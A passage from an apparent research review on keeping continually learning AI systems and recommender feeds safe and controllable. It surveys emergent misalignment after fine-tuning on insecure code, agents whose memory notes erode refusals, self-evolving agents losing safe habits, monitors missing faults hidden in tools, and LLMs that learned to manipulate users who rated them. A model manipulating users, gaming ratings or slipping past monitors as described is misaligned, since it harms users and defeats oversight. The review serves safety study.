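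The damage also depends on what the model learned before. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two models on programming, German summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders. The attack success rate rose in every order, on average from 52 to 69 per cent for Mistral-7B and from 6 to 34 per cent for Llama-3-8B.

For Llama, the final figure ranged from 20 to 52 per cent depending on the order of the updates. The update on science questions added about 5 points when it came first and 13 or 22 points when it came last. A company that tested this update only on the release version would have badly underestimated its effect on a later version, so the definition has to cover sequences of updates.

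### Emergent misalignment

Training can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with the task. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then gave harmful answers to questions that were not about programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Unlike with lost refusals, the user has not asked for anything harmful.

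The content of the training data mattered. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that training on secure code did not have the same effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the prompts presented as teaching material. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues later measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). Before fine-tuning, the model gave misaligned answers to 0.08 per cent of general questions. The figure was 4 per cent after training on insecure code, and 20 to 26 per cent after training on subtly bad advice about medicine, law or security. It stayed below 0.5 per cent after training on good advice about the same subjects.

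Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Domingues and colleagues describe it as robust across model families and sizes, but *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempted replication that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced the effect, but found it sensitive to minor properties of the training data.

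Some of the disagreement comes from how studies measure bad behaviour. Many use fewer than fifty questions and a second language model as judge, and the results change with the questions, the judge and the pass mark. Domingues and colleagues instead score eight kinds of bad behaviour on 3,202 test items, leave out items on the same subject as the training data, and compare each model with one trained on good answers to the same prompts. They found that models with almost the same overall rate of bad behaviour could misbehave in very different ways. A stability limit on one overall score could therefore miss a model that has become less abusive and more deceptive.

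The coding assistant seems exposed to emergent misalignment, because its users sometimes accept insecure code and its training then rewards that code. The effect is probably much weaker than in the insecure-code experiments, though only testing could rule it out. The assistant's data are mostly sound code, whereas every example in the experiments was bad. When Kaczér and colleagues added 5 per cent of ordinary harmless examples, misaligned answers after training on insecure code fell from 4 to 0.6 per cent.

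### When only the memory or tools change

An agent's behaviour can change even when its weights stay fixed. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a set of software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without those notes.

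| | Without notes | With notes | With notes, plus a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

The agent's memories came from ordinary programming work, but they weakened its refusals. Warning the agent to treat them as references and make its own decision undid only about a third of the damage. The study compared these memories with an empty memory, so it does not show whether particular strategies in them weakened the refusals or whether any long text about solving coding problems would have done so.

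Shao and colleagues use "misevolution" for harmful changes caused by an agent's own learning, and they found that these changes followed different patterns in different parts of an agent. When models trained on data they had generated themselves, their safety declined gradually. In a simulated customer service job, an agent with a growing memory behaved steadily for 50 rounds. It then refunded an unreasonable request, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. By round 60, its behaviour had collapsed. A monitor that extrapolated from the first 50 rounds would have given no warning.

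Success on easy tasks can also weaken a model's careful habits. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, gave small models maths problems and a choice between reasoning directly, which deducted 0.2 points, and using a programming tool, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer added 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore improves the expected score if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than about 42 percentage points on an easy problem, but by only 10 on a hard one. The models saw zero to five rounds of easy problems, with the results in their context window, and then faced hard ones.

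| Model | Tool use on hard problems, before and after five rounds | Accuracy on hard problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45% → 25% | 55% → 50% |
| The same, trained to prefer the tool (DPO) | 59% → 29% | 62% → 49% |
| The same, rewarded for using the tool (GRPO) | 57% → 17% | 59% → 45% |

Training had given the last two models better habits, but after five rounds both were less accurate than the model without that training. Han and colleagues call this a tipping process, in which behaviour switches suddenly from following the original training to following recent rewards. Their figures for tool use look more like a steady decline, since the rewarded model's rate fell in every round, with the largest drop in the first. Choosing a tool is a habit of good work rather than a safety rule, so the experiment is indirect evidence about safety.

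In a second experiment, agents were trained to follow a rule against colluding, and whether the effect lasted depended on what they then experienced. Eight agents chose simultaneously whether to collude, and could see everyone's earlier choices and results. Colluding multiplied an agent's capital by 1.2 if enough others joined in and by 0.8 if not, while abstaining left it unchanged. Colluding therefore increases capital on average if the chance of success is above one half. When four colluders were enough, training cut the initial collusion rate from 77 to 36 per cent at best, but the rate climbed again as agents saw collusion succeed. When success required six or eight colluders, early failures discouraged the other agents from colluding.

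### When a new lesson replaces an old one

An agent can also learn a safe habit after release and then lose it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, studied agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory or code while their weights stay fixed. In one test, the agent first handled 50 requests with missing details, where the right response was to ask the user for them. It then handled 50 complete requests, where asking was a mistake.

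With GEPA, a method that rewrites a shared set of instructions, the agent initially asked for clarification on about 5 per cent of incomplete requests. This rose to 30 per cent after the first block and fell to 11 per cent after the second. Its accuracy on these requests rose by 15.5 points and then fell by 13, so it lost most of that gain. The agent had replaced "ask first" with "act directly", but it needed a rule for when to do each.

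Chen and colleagues separate what an agent gains on a group of tasks while training on it, called plasticity, from what it loses on that group while learning others. The losses include forgetting and interference with tasks the agent has not yet met. Averaged over four series of tasks, GEPA gained 6.2 points and lost 4.3. A method that stores separate memories and retrieves the most similar one gained 3.3 and lost 1.9. Retrieval did not solve the problem of conflicting lessons either, because complete and incomplete requests look alike. By the end of the clarification test, the method retrieved a memory from the wrong group for 52 per cent of the incomplete requests.

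A gate did not reliably help. Another method, Meta-Harness, accepted an edit only if it improved results on the current tasks. In a longer series, the agent learned to ask for clarification in 61 per cent of incomplete cases. The gate then approved an edit that told the agent to act immediately, and the figure fell to 8.5 per cent. The gate worked as designed, but it did not test whether the agent still asked for clarification. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) proposes an evaluator that also checks whether earlier successes have been lost, as the SAGE gate does.

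### How often learning is to blame

An agent that misbehaves after learning might have misbehaved without it. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each learning agent with a copy that does not learn. Both act as a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health and financial records. The learning agent completes a series of ordinary tasks and may change its operating rules, memory or tools. *SEABench* then switches learning off and tests both agents on tasks that they can complete safely.

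The researchers searched for tasks that the learning agents failed and their copies passed, rewriting each task up to five times. In the final safety tests, the learning agents failed 44 per cent and the copies failed none. Across all 3,435 candidate tasks, the learning agents failed 32 per cent and the copies 24 per cent, so most of the failures would probably have occurred without any learning. Even this smaller gap may overstate the effect of learning, because the researchers were trying to widen it.

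The comparison shows the combined effect of all an agent's changes. Das and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether each failure stemmed from an earlier update, but proving that one change was responsible would require comparing the agent with a copy that differs only in that change. They leave this to future work. In one of their examples, an agent wrote a tool that made removing private details optional, when it should have been the default.

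Changes to tools led to failures in 56 per cent of the selected tests, compared with 39 per cent for operating rules and 37 per cent for memory. A monitor that read one model's written reasoning stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of safe ones. It caught around 90 per cent of failures due to rules or memory but only 55 per cent of those due to tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool. For the self-editing agent, a reviewer would have to inspect the code as well as the agent's plans.

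### Rehearsing safe behaviour

The most direct way to prevent forgetting is replay, in which the developer stores a few hundred safety examples and mixes them into every later round of training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 safety examples to each 5,000 task examples. The safety examples consisted of 350 harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 harmless requests paired with helpful answers.

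The model can practise in two ways. It can learn to reproduce the stored answers, or it can learn to match the scores that the release version gave to each possible next token. The training objective combines them:

Total error = task error + β × (error on stored answers) + α × (squared difference from the release version's scores)

Setting α or β to zero switches one of them off. The table gives the results after all three tasks, averaged over three orders.

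| Training | Mistral: harmful requests carried out | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests carried out | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release version | 52% | 13% | 6% | 72% |
| No replay | 70% | 4% | 38% | 11% |
| Stored answers | 1% | 66% | 1% | 77% |
| Release version's scores | 47% | 18% | 5% | 75% |
| Both | 7% | 61% | 1% | 72% |

Stored answers made Mistral much safer, but it also refused two-thirds of the harmless requests. Matching the release version's scores kept both safety and the refusal rate on harmless requests close to where they started, whether that was good or bad. Performance on the three tasks hardly changed under any method, so a company that measured only task scores would not have noticed the extra refusals. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado made half the stored examples harmless, Mistral's refusal rate on harmless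 requests fell by 11 to 15 points, but the share of harmful requests it carried out rose by 1 to 6 points.

The choice of examples also matters for emergent misalignment. For each ordinary answer in a large collection, Kaczér and colleagues compared the predictions of aligned models with those of deliberately misaligned ones. They chose the answers that the misaligned models predicted worst relative to the aligned models, and left out refusals, which had made the model's answers less coherent. Adding 5 per cent of these examples cut misaligned answers by 94 per cent on average, and the model still learned its new task.

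### Limiting how far the model moves

A developer can also penalise a model for drifting from its release version, without storing any safety examples. The usual penalty measures how much the model's next-token probabilities differ from the release version's on the new training data. In Kaczér and colleagues' tests, it cut misaligned answers from 25 to 2 per cent after training on bad legal advice. How much the penalty hindered learning depended on how unusual the new task was. With the penalty, the model could not learn an artificial algebra in which the arithmetic signs had swapped meanings, scoring at most 1 per cent where ordinary training reached 30 per cent or more. But it learned to answer questions in Faroese slightly better than with ordinary training.

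Penalising changes in the model's internal activity, a different measure of distance, had almost no effect on misalignment in the same tests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tracked the internal direction most closely associated with refusing. In Mistral, matching the release version's scores left this direction almost unchanged, yet the model carried out 47 per cent of harmful requests. Training on stored answers moved the direction much further but reduced the figure to 1 per cent. Limiting internal change is therefore a poor substitute for testing behaviour.

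Other methods restrict which weights may change, or in which direction. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how much each weight matters to safe behaviour and penalises changes to the important ones more heavily. A-GEM removes the part of each update that would raise the error on stored safety examples. In the earlier example, with *g*ₙ = (2, −1) and *g*ₛ = (0, 1), it replaces *g*ₙ with (2, 0), so the model still learns from the first component and the second no longer damages safety. SafeLoRA compares each block of weight changes with the change made by safety training, and projects the block onto the direction of that safety change if the two differ too much.

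Alssum and colleagues tested these methods on Llama 2. Their form of replay, DER, trains the model to match the release version's scores on stored examples, while LwF trains it to match the release version's internal activity on the new task.

| Method | Harmful requests carried out after harmless maths training | After maths training with 10% harmful examples | Maths score after harmless training |
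|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0% | 76.7% | 24.8% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 22.0% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.7% | 20.4% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 16.6% | 22.6% |
| EWC | 44.8% | Not tested | 23.8% |
| SafeLoRA | Not tested | 24.4% | Not tested |

EWC did badly on maths, and on programming it cut the task score from 20.7 to 8.5 per cent. A-GEM worked well until the new data directly contradicted the safety examples. With LwF, attack success jumped to 56 per cent when the share of harmful examples rose from 10 to 20 per cent. DER was the most resistant, keeping attack success below 5 per cent even with 30 per cent harmful data. However, with 10 per cent harmful data it refused 14 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 3 per cent for LwF.

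### Repeating character training

Character training aims to give a model lasting dispositions, such as honesty and concern for the user, which should apply even in situations that no safety example describes. A developer could repeat a short course of it before deploying each new version. The closest evidence comes from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which trained some models on the desired values from the start. After further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, every model did worse on tests of values, but those that had learned the values earliest still did best. Learning the values early did not clearly protect models against jailbreaks, whose success rate rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought the rate back to about 2 per cent.

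Repair after training seems harder than rehearsal during it. When Shao and colleagues gave a self-trained model a short course of safety training, its share of safe answers rose only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below the original level. *An Emergent Mirage* at first found that a few good examples could undo misalignment almost at once, but much of this effect depended on the length of the answers. When the researchers equalised the lengths, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair.

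Some countermeasures may hide misalignment instead of removing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites work in which three such methods reduced misalignment, but some remained and appeared only in certain contexts, including harmless ones. A standard test could miss this remaining misalignment.

### Safety training is no longer the last step

These results support a broader argument against continual learning. Before release, a developer can choose the training data, put safety training near the end and test the result. If the system keeps learning after release, the last stage of its training is its own work, which nobody has selected with safety in mind. A sales agent, for example, might gradually learn to mislead customers because doing so closes deals. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data also achieves less if the system can learn it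 later.

The order of training seems to matter. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite a two-task study by Ung and colleagues in which safety declined more when task training came after safety training than when it came before.

Developers can confine learning to readable, bounded updates, such as a page of notes that someone can delete, but limiting the amount of text does not limit how much behaviour changes. The refusal rate of Shao and colleagues' agent fell by 45 points because of notes that anyone could read.

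The other reply is that better character training could withstand later learning. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* expresses hope for methods that make a model's character much harder to override, even by fine-tuning its weights directly. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* offers some support, since early values kept their lead, but they still weakened. Repeating the training every cycle looks more promising for now, because replay worked in several experiments and requires few extra resources. However, the longest series of different tasks in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments had three steps, and the coding assistant goes through that many updates in 15 hours.

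### Stable but still correctable

A system can meet the stability condition simply because it is hard to change, but that is not enough if its original behaviour was unsafe. Mistral's release version carried out 52 per cent of harmful requests, so matching its scores preserved a serious fault. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) finds that a distance penalty pulls a model back towards its starting point whether the change was harmful or beneficial.

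Suppose engineers want to raise the share of harmful requests a model refuses from *s*₀ = 0.50 to *c* = 0.98, and training chooses the *s* that minimises

(*s* − *c*)² + λ(*s* − *s*₀)²

The minimum is at *s* = (*c* + λ*s*₀)/(1 + λ). With λ = 3, the refusal rate rises by only a quarter of the intended amount, to 0.62. A smaller λ would allow more of the correction but protect less against bad lessons from use.

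The desired behaviour can also change. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) notes that new regulations, new cultural norms or newly discovered faults can require corrections after release. It proposes training on current preferences with an added term that keeps the model close to earlier, approved behaviour. Its formula includes a weight like λ, so the developer still has to decide how strongly to preserve the earlier behaviour.

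The developer can ease this conflict by keeping the system anchored to an approved version while it learns from use, and switching the anchor off when the controller decides to correct it. Engineers then make the correction, test the result and adopt it as the new reference. Stored answers suit this approach better than the release version's scores, because people can rewrite an answer that turns out to be wrong. Only the controller should be able to change the reference, which guards against bio-creep.

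For the coding assistant, a definition could require that across 100 simulated updates, with users' sessions in varied orders, attack success never rises by more than two percentage points and over-refusal never rises by more than five. The test requests must not appear in the rehearsal data. Engineers must also be able to lower either rate by ten percentage points within ten versions if they decide its release level was too high.

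Testing this properly would take a lot of computing. If 20 simulated histories all passed, the company could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than 14 per cent of such histories would fail. Those 20 histories would take 2,000 training runs, more than a year of the assistant's ordinary updates. The company would probably have to use shorter histories or a smaller model, and argue that the results also apply to the assistant its customers use.

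## Controllable as free of harmful feedback: recommender systems and learning from users

Even when a developer carefully rehearses safe behaviour, users still supply most of the coding assistant's training data, and what they do depends partly on what the assistant has shown them. The video feed has a simpler version of this feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from. A system is controllable in this sense if the controller can measure how much the system changes its users and its future data, and can keep that change within a set limit. Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act legally requires part of this for high-risk systems.

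### How a feed shapes its own training data

Suppose the video feed shows clip A 900 times and clip B 100 times, and viewers click on A 90 times and on B 15 times. B is the better clip, because 15 per cent of the people who saw it clicked, compared with 10 per cent for A. But a feed that learns from the number of clicks will rank A higher and show it even more the next night.

The company can correct for this by dividing each clip's clicks by the chance that the feed showed it. A then scores 90/0.9 = 100 and B scores 15/0.1 = 150. The correction works only if the company records those chances and keeps showing every clip some of the time, since a clip that nobody sees gets no clicks to correct.

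*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates what happens without a correction. The simulated platform had 100 users and added ten items every round. Each user had fixed tastes and each round chose the item with the highest value of (apparent worth) × *n*^−0.8, where *n* is the item's place in the list. A user therefore picked the tenth item over the first only if its apparent worth was more than six times as high.

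The similarity between two users' choices was the number of items both had chosen divided by the number either had chosen. The baseline was an ideal recommender that knew what each user would enjoy. When a recommender trained only once, similar users became slightly more alike than under the ideal one, but the effect faded. When it retrained every round, the excess similarity kept growing, with no matching gain in how much users enjoyed their choices. This happened with all four realistic types of recommender. The users who benefited least from the platform were generally those whose choices had moved closest to another user's.

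Two recommenders could make users equally alike but spread users' attention across items very differently, so a company that tracked only one of these effects could miss the other. In a preliminary trial, weighting, the kind of correction described above, made users both less alike and better off.

### When interests run away

The simulated users' tastes never changed, so the loop narrowed only what they chose. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies users whose tastes do change. In its simplest model, each time the system shows an item, the user's interest in it is multiplied by 1 + *k* and a constant is added. The factor 1 + *k* works like *a* in the earlier steering example. If *k* is between −2 and 0, interest settles at a fixed level. If *k* is above 0, interest almost always grows exponentially in the positive or negative direction.

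Jiang and colleagues also cover users who respond partly at random. They call interest in an item weakly degenerate if it eventually passes any given limit, even if it sometimes comes back. This happens if the system keeps showing the item and there is some level above which interest always has a chance of rising and below which it always has a chance of falling. Interest that wanders at random meets this condition, so weak degeneracy alone is poor evidence that a feed is doing harm. Interest is strongly degenerate if it moves away for good. This happens if, in addition, no single change in interest exceeds a fixed size and, at extreme levels, the average change is further outward by at least a fixed amount.

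In the simulation, a recommender showed one user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. The chance of a click rose with the user's interest in an item, from 50 per cent at an interest of 0 to 73 per cent at 1. For about half the items, clicking raised interest by up to 0.01 and not clicking lowered it by the same amount. For the others the effect was reversed, as when people tire of something. If interest in an item of the first kind starts at 1 and changes by 0.01 each time, it rises by 0.0046 on average the first time the user sees the item, and by nearly 0.01 once the user clicks almost every time.

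Every recommender except the one that chose at random soon narrowed its list to the five items that clicks reinforced most. A recommender that knew the user's interests perfectly shifted them faster than two standard methods that had to learn them from clicks. Adding a little randomness to the perfect recommender sped up the shift, because it helped the system discover items with even stronger effects, while adding a lot slowed it down. The best remedy combined continued exploration with a steady supply of new items, so that the user rarely saw any item often enough for interest in it to become extreme.

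Studies of real users have found weaker and more mixed effects. According to Jiang and colleagues' review, Nguyen and colleagues found that both the films MovieLens recommended and the films its users chose became less varied over time. But Bakshy and colleagues found that on Facebook people's own choices did more than the ranking algorithm to create echo chambers, and three studies of online news found evidence against such effects. Flaxman and colleagues linked online services both to more political polarisation and to more contact with opposing views.

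The simulations leave out that real people also get bored, talk to friends and use other sources. They show that a feed can drive interests to extremes if users respond in a certain way, but not that users do respond that way. The field studies are only partly reassuring, because many of them concern politics and news, and interest in gambling or dieting may respond differently to a feed. The video company would have to measure the effect on its own viewers.

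### When retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a condition under which repeated retraining converges. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is risky may charge more interest, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

Let θ be the model's weights, *D*(θ) the distribution of data that arises while those weights are in use, and ℓ(*v*; θ) the model's error on a data point *v*. Retraining chooses the new weights, θ′, that give the smallest average error on data from *D*(θ). A stable point is a set of weights that retraining leaves unchanged. Whether retraining reaches one depends on three numbers:

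- ε is the sensitivity of the data, the furthest that *D*(θ) can move for each unit of change in the weights. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average amount by which one would have to shift the data points to turn one into the other.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the error, which describes how sharply it rises as the weights move away from their best values.
- β is the greatest rate at which the slope of the error changes when either the weights or the data change.

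Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two versions of the model by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, so retraining converges to a single stable point wherever it starts.

Suppose θ is the number of hours of cooking clips that the feed expects a viewer to watch each week. The viewer would watch one hour without any encouragement, and every hour the feed predicts leads it to show more clips, which adds ε hours. If the error is ½(*v* − θ)², the best prediction is the average of the data, so retraining gives

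θ′ = 1 + εθ

The slope of this error is θ − *v*, which changes by one unit when either θ or *v* does, so γ and β are both 1 and retraining converges if ε is below 1. With ε = 0.5 and a start at 0, the predictions are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, settling at 2. With ε = 1.1, they are 1, 2.1, 3.31 and so on, and they pass the 168 hours in a week at the 31st retraining. Something outside the model, such as the viewer's need for sleep, would have to stop the growth.

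These cases can be hard to tell apart when the record is short. With ε = 0.95, the predictions converge on 20 hours, but after 30 retrainings they have reached only 15.7 hours and are still rising. A company that looked at one month of nightly updates would see steady growth and could not easily tell whether it would stop.

Retraining can also make predictions alternate without ever settling. Suppose 30 per cent of a group of patients deteriorate without treatment and 10 per cent with it, and staff treat the group whenever the hospital model predicts a risk above 25 per cent. Each month, staff refit the model on the previous month's records alone. After a month without treatment, the model predicts 30 per cent, so staff treat the group. The next version predicts 10 per cent, so they stop, and the prediction then returns to 30 per cent. No stable point exists, because a tiny change in the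 prediction can determine whether staff treat the group. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example of the same kind.

They also prove that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their conditions is missing, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, confirms this. One condition, that γ is above zero everywhere, does not generally hold for neural networks, so the theorem does not cover the coding assistant or a feed with millions of weights. The theory also assumes that the same weights always produce the same data, but a viewer who has watched cooking clips for a year may not respond to a given feed as they did in the first week.

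### Why a stable model can still be a bad one

In the cooking example with ε = 0.5, the feed predicts two hours and the viewer watches two hours. The model is stable, but this means only that it fits the data it helped to create. The viewer still watches twice as much as they would have without encouragement.

A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that its own use produces, and a performatively optimal model has the lowest such risk. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a performatively optimal model need not be stable, and their example can be adapted to the feed. Suppose there are two equally large groups of viewers, and without the feed's influence the first would click on a cooking clip 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent. The model predicts 50 + θ per cent for the first group and 50 − θ for the second, and showing clips according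 to these predictions moves each group's real rate a further 0.2θ points away from 50.

| | θ | Predicted click rates | Real click rates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 25 | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal model | 33.3 | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

The optimal model exaggerates, which makes each prediction less accurate than it could be. But the exaggeration pushes the groups further apart, and a click that happens 77 per cent of the time is easier to predict than one that happens 75 per cent of the time. The model therefore achieves the lowest error partly by making viewers more extreme.

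Stable and optimal models are at most 2*L*ε/γ apart, where *L* is the greatest rate at which the error changes with the data, so they are close together if the data respond only slightly to the model. When the response is stronger, they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which, for ε between γ/2β and γ/β, the only stable point has the highest possible performative risk. Retraining reliably converges to that point, so a company could be reassured that its feed had settled down when it had actually reached the worst possible model.

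### Changing users instead of serving them

A recommender can improve its score by predicting its users better or by making them easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study the second method in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean any change in a system's inputs that its own behaviour causes. Such changes can be good, as when a collision alarm helps drivers avoid crashes, but they are harmful when the system improves its score by changing people in ways its designers did not intend.

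Whether a system exploits this depends on how it learns. In one test, a model repeatedly predicted two random numbers, both with an average of zero, so the best prediction for the current step was always zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became easier to predict at the next step. This added at least 0.25 to the current squared error, so it lowered the total error only if it reduced later error by more than it added.

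Ordinary training passed the test, because it adjusts the weights only to reduce the current error. Adding population-based training often made the system fail. This method runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. It compares results over longer periods, so it favours learners whose predictions happened to make later targets easier to predict. In a simulated news service, users' interests changed under every method, but they changed sooner, faster and further under population-based training.

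Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

The video company may have a similar outer loop without realising it. If its staff try several versions of the feed for a month and keep the one with the most clicks, they select for anything that raised clicks, including changes in viewers' tastes. Anyone inspecting the feed's update rule therefore has to check these product tests too, even if the nightly training looks harmless.

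### What to compare changed preferences with

To limit how much a feed changes its viewers, the company needs to know what they would have been like otherwise. Suppose a viewer's interest in gambling clips, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.2 when they joined and is 0.6 a year later. That is a rise of 0.4, but if their interest would have reached 0.5 while watching randomly chosen clips, the feed contributed only 0.1.

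*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) uses both comparisons. It proposes estimating, before release, how a recommender would change users' preferences, and penalising changes that stray too far from a "safe" range. In simulations, recommenders trained with the penalty stayed significantly closer to that range. The method needs a model of how preferences lead to choices, because nobody can observe preferences directly.

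Neither a viewer's starting interests nor a random feed is a neutral baseline. Measuring change from the starting point counts a teenager's growing interest in politics as damage. A random feed also influences people, and in Jiang and colleagues' simulation it still drove interests to extremes, though slowly. The company can at least make the random comparison properly by randomly assigning some viewers to such a feed. It should then show every group the same set of clips from time to time, since clicks on different feeds are weak evidence of differences in taste.

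The deeper problem is which preferences should count when a user's preferences change. Suppose a viewer now values an hour of gambling clips at −5, but would value it at +5 after a year of watching them. A feed optimized for the later preference can score higher by creating it. Optimizing only for the earlier preference avoids this, but then the feed can never respond to a real change of mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a mathematical framework for such cases and compares eight possible objectives for the system. Each may either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

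Krueger and colleagues suggest the more modest aim of removing a system's incentive to change people. They think this is often better than giving it an incentive to keep people as they are, because people should still be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument. A company that takes this view would focus on what its training and product tests reward, and would not need to decide what every viewer ought to like.

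### What viewers can reach

Viewers can also act as controllers. *Recommendations and User Agency* (2019) applies the idea of a reachable set to them. An item is reachable for a user if some change in that user's behaviour would make the system recommend it. The user might edit old ratings or react differently to the next batch of recommendations. Giving each change a difficulty score shows how hard the item is to reach.

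Some items may be out of reach whatever the user does. Suppose a feed represents a viewer by two numbers that cannot be negative, *p* for cooking and *q* for sport, and shows only the clip with the highest score. A cooking clip scores *p*, a sports clip scores *q*, and a clip about athletes' meals scores 0.4*p* + 0.4*q*. The larger of *p* and *q* is always at least half their sum, so the third clip never has the highest score, and no pattern of clicks will make the feed show it, even to a viewer who would love it.

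Calculating reachability requires access to the model, so outsiders have instead tested whether the buttons that platforms provide have any effect. In *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), 22,722 volunteers used a browser extension from the Mozilla Foundation. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube and randomly assigned each participant to a group. Depending on the group, pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or none. Researchers then checked whether later recommendations resembled the rejected videos.

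"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations, according to Mozilla's summary. Removing the video from the viewing history prevented 29 per cent, "Dislike" 12 per cent and "Not interested" 11 per cent. YouTube objected that the controls apply to a particular video or channel and are not meant to block a whole topic (TechRadar, *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*). That is a fair point about the buttons' design, but it means viewers have no control made for avoiding a topic.

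*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports a very different result from accounts run by software. Each account watched 40 videos on one political or religious topic, then used one method to try to remove that topic from its recommendations. The "Not interested" button worked best, removing 88 per cent of the topic's recommendations from the homepage. None of the methods significantly changed the recommendations beside a video that was playing. In a survey of 300 American adults who used YouTube, 44 per cent did not know the "Not interested" button existed.

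The newest of these audits, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), examines TikTok's main feed. The researchers trained accounts to receive clips about cooking, fitness or sports betting, and found a way to copy an account's viewing history to new accounts so that they could test different responses from the same starting point. In a first test, cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16 per cent for those that skipped it, and 4.75 per cent for those that marked it "Not interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of a new account.

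| Study | Who used the button | Effect of "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, YouTube | Volunteers | Prevented 11% of similar recommendations |
| Liu and colleagues, YouTube | Software | Removed 88% of the topic from the homepage |
| Kaplan and colleagues, TikTok | Software | 84% less of the topic than with continued watching |

The software rejected a topic every time and simulated no other interests. Mozilla's volunteers could reject one video and watch a similar one the next day, and their results included recommendations beside videos, where the buttons worked less well. The two YouTube studies also counted different things as unwanted. Together they suggest that users can steer a homepage if they persist, but that occasional clicks have little effect. The audits also suggest that a feed does not inevitably narrow to one subject. In Liu and colleagues' study, a topic never filled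 more than half the homepage, and on TikTok it reached 38 to 45 per cent during the initial training, even though the accounts watched every relevant clip.

Kaplan and colleagues then tested how long the effect lasted. After 200 clips, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and watched it again. Among accounts that had only skipped it, the topic returned in 11 of 15 runs, meaning that they received significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping. Among accounts that had used "Not interested", it returned in 5 of 15 runs. Many viewers want a feed that responds to renewed interest, but for someone trying to give up gambling, one bad evening can undo weeks of effort.

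For the video feed, a definition could include a test of the feedback loop. The company would show a randomly chosen 1 per cent of viewers extra clips on one topic for a week, then train a separate copy of the feed on their data alone. The feed passes if at least half of the difference from a matching group has disappeared after ten retrainings. Viewers would also need their own test. Within a week, at least 90 per cent of volunteers who reject a topic ten times should see its share fall to no more than two percentage points from a new viewer's level. It should stay there through a month of ordinary viewing unless they choose to bring the topic back.

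### Language models trained for approval

Language models can learn from their users' approval in the same way. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on repeated rounds of simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. At first, the model's behaviour was almost entirely harmless in most of the tests. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging simulated users who wanted to take drugs or steal to do so, because those users approved.

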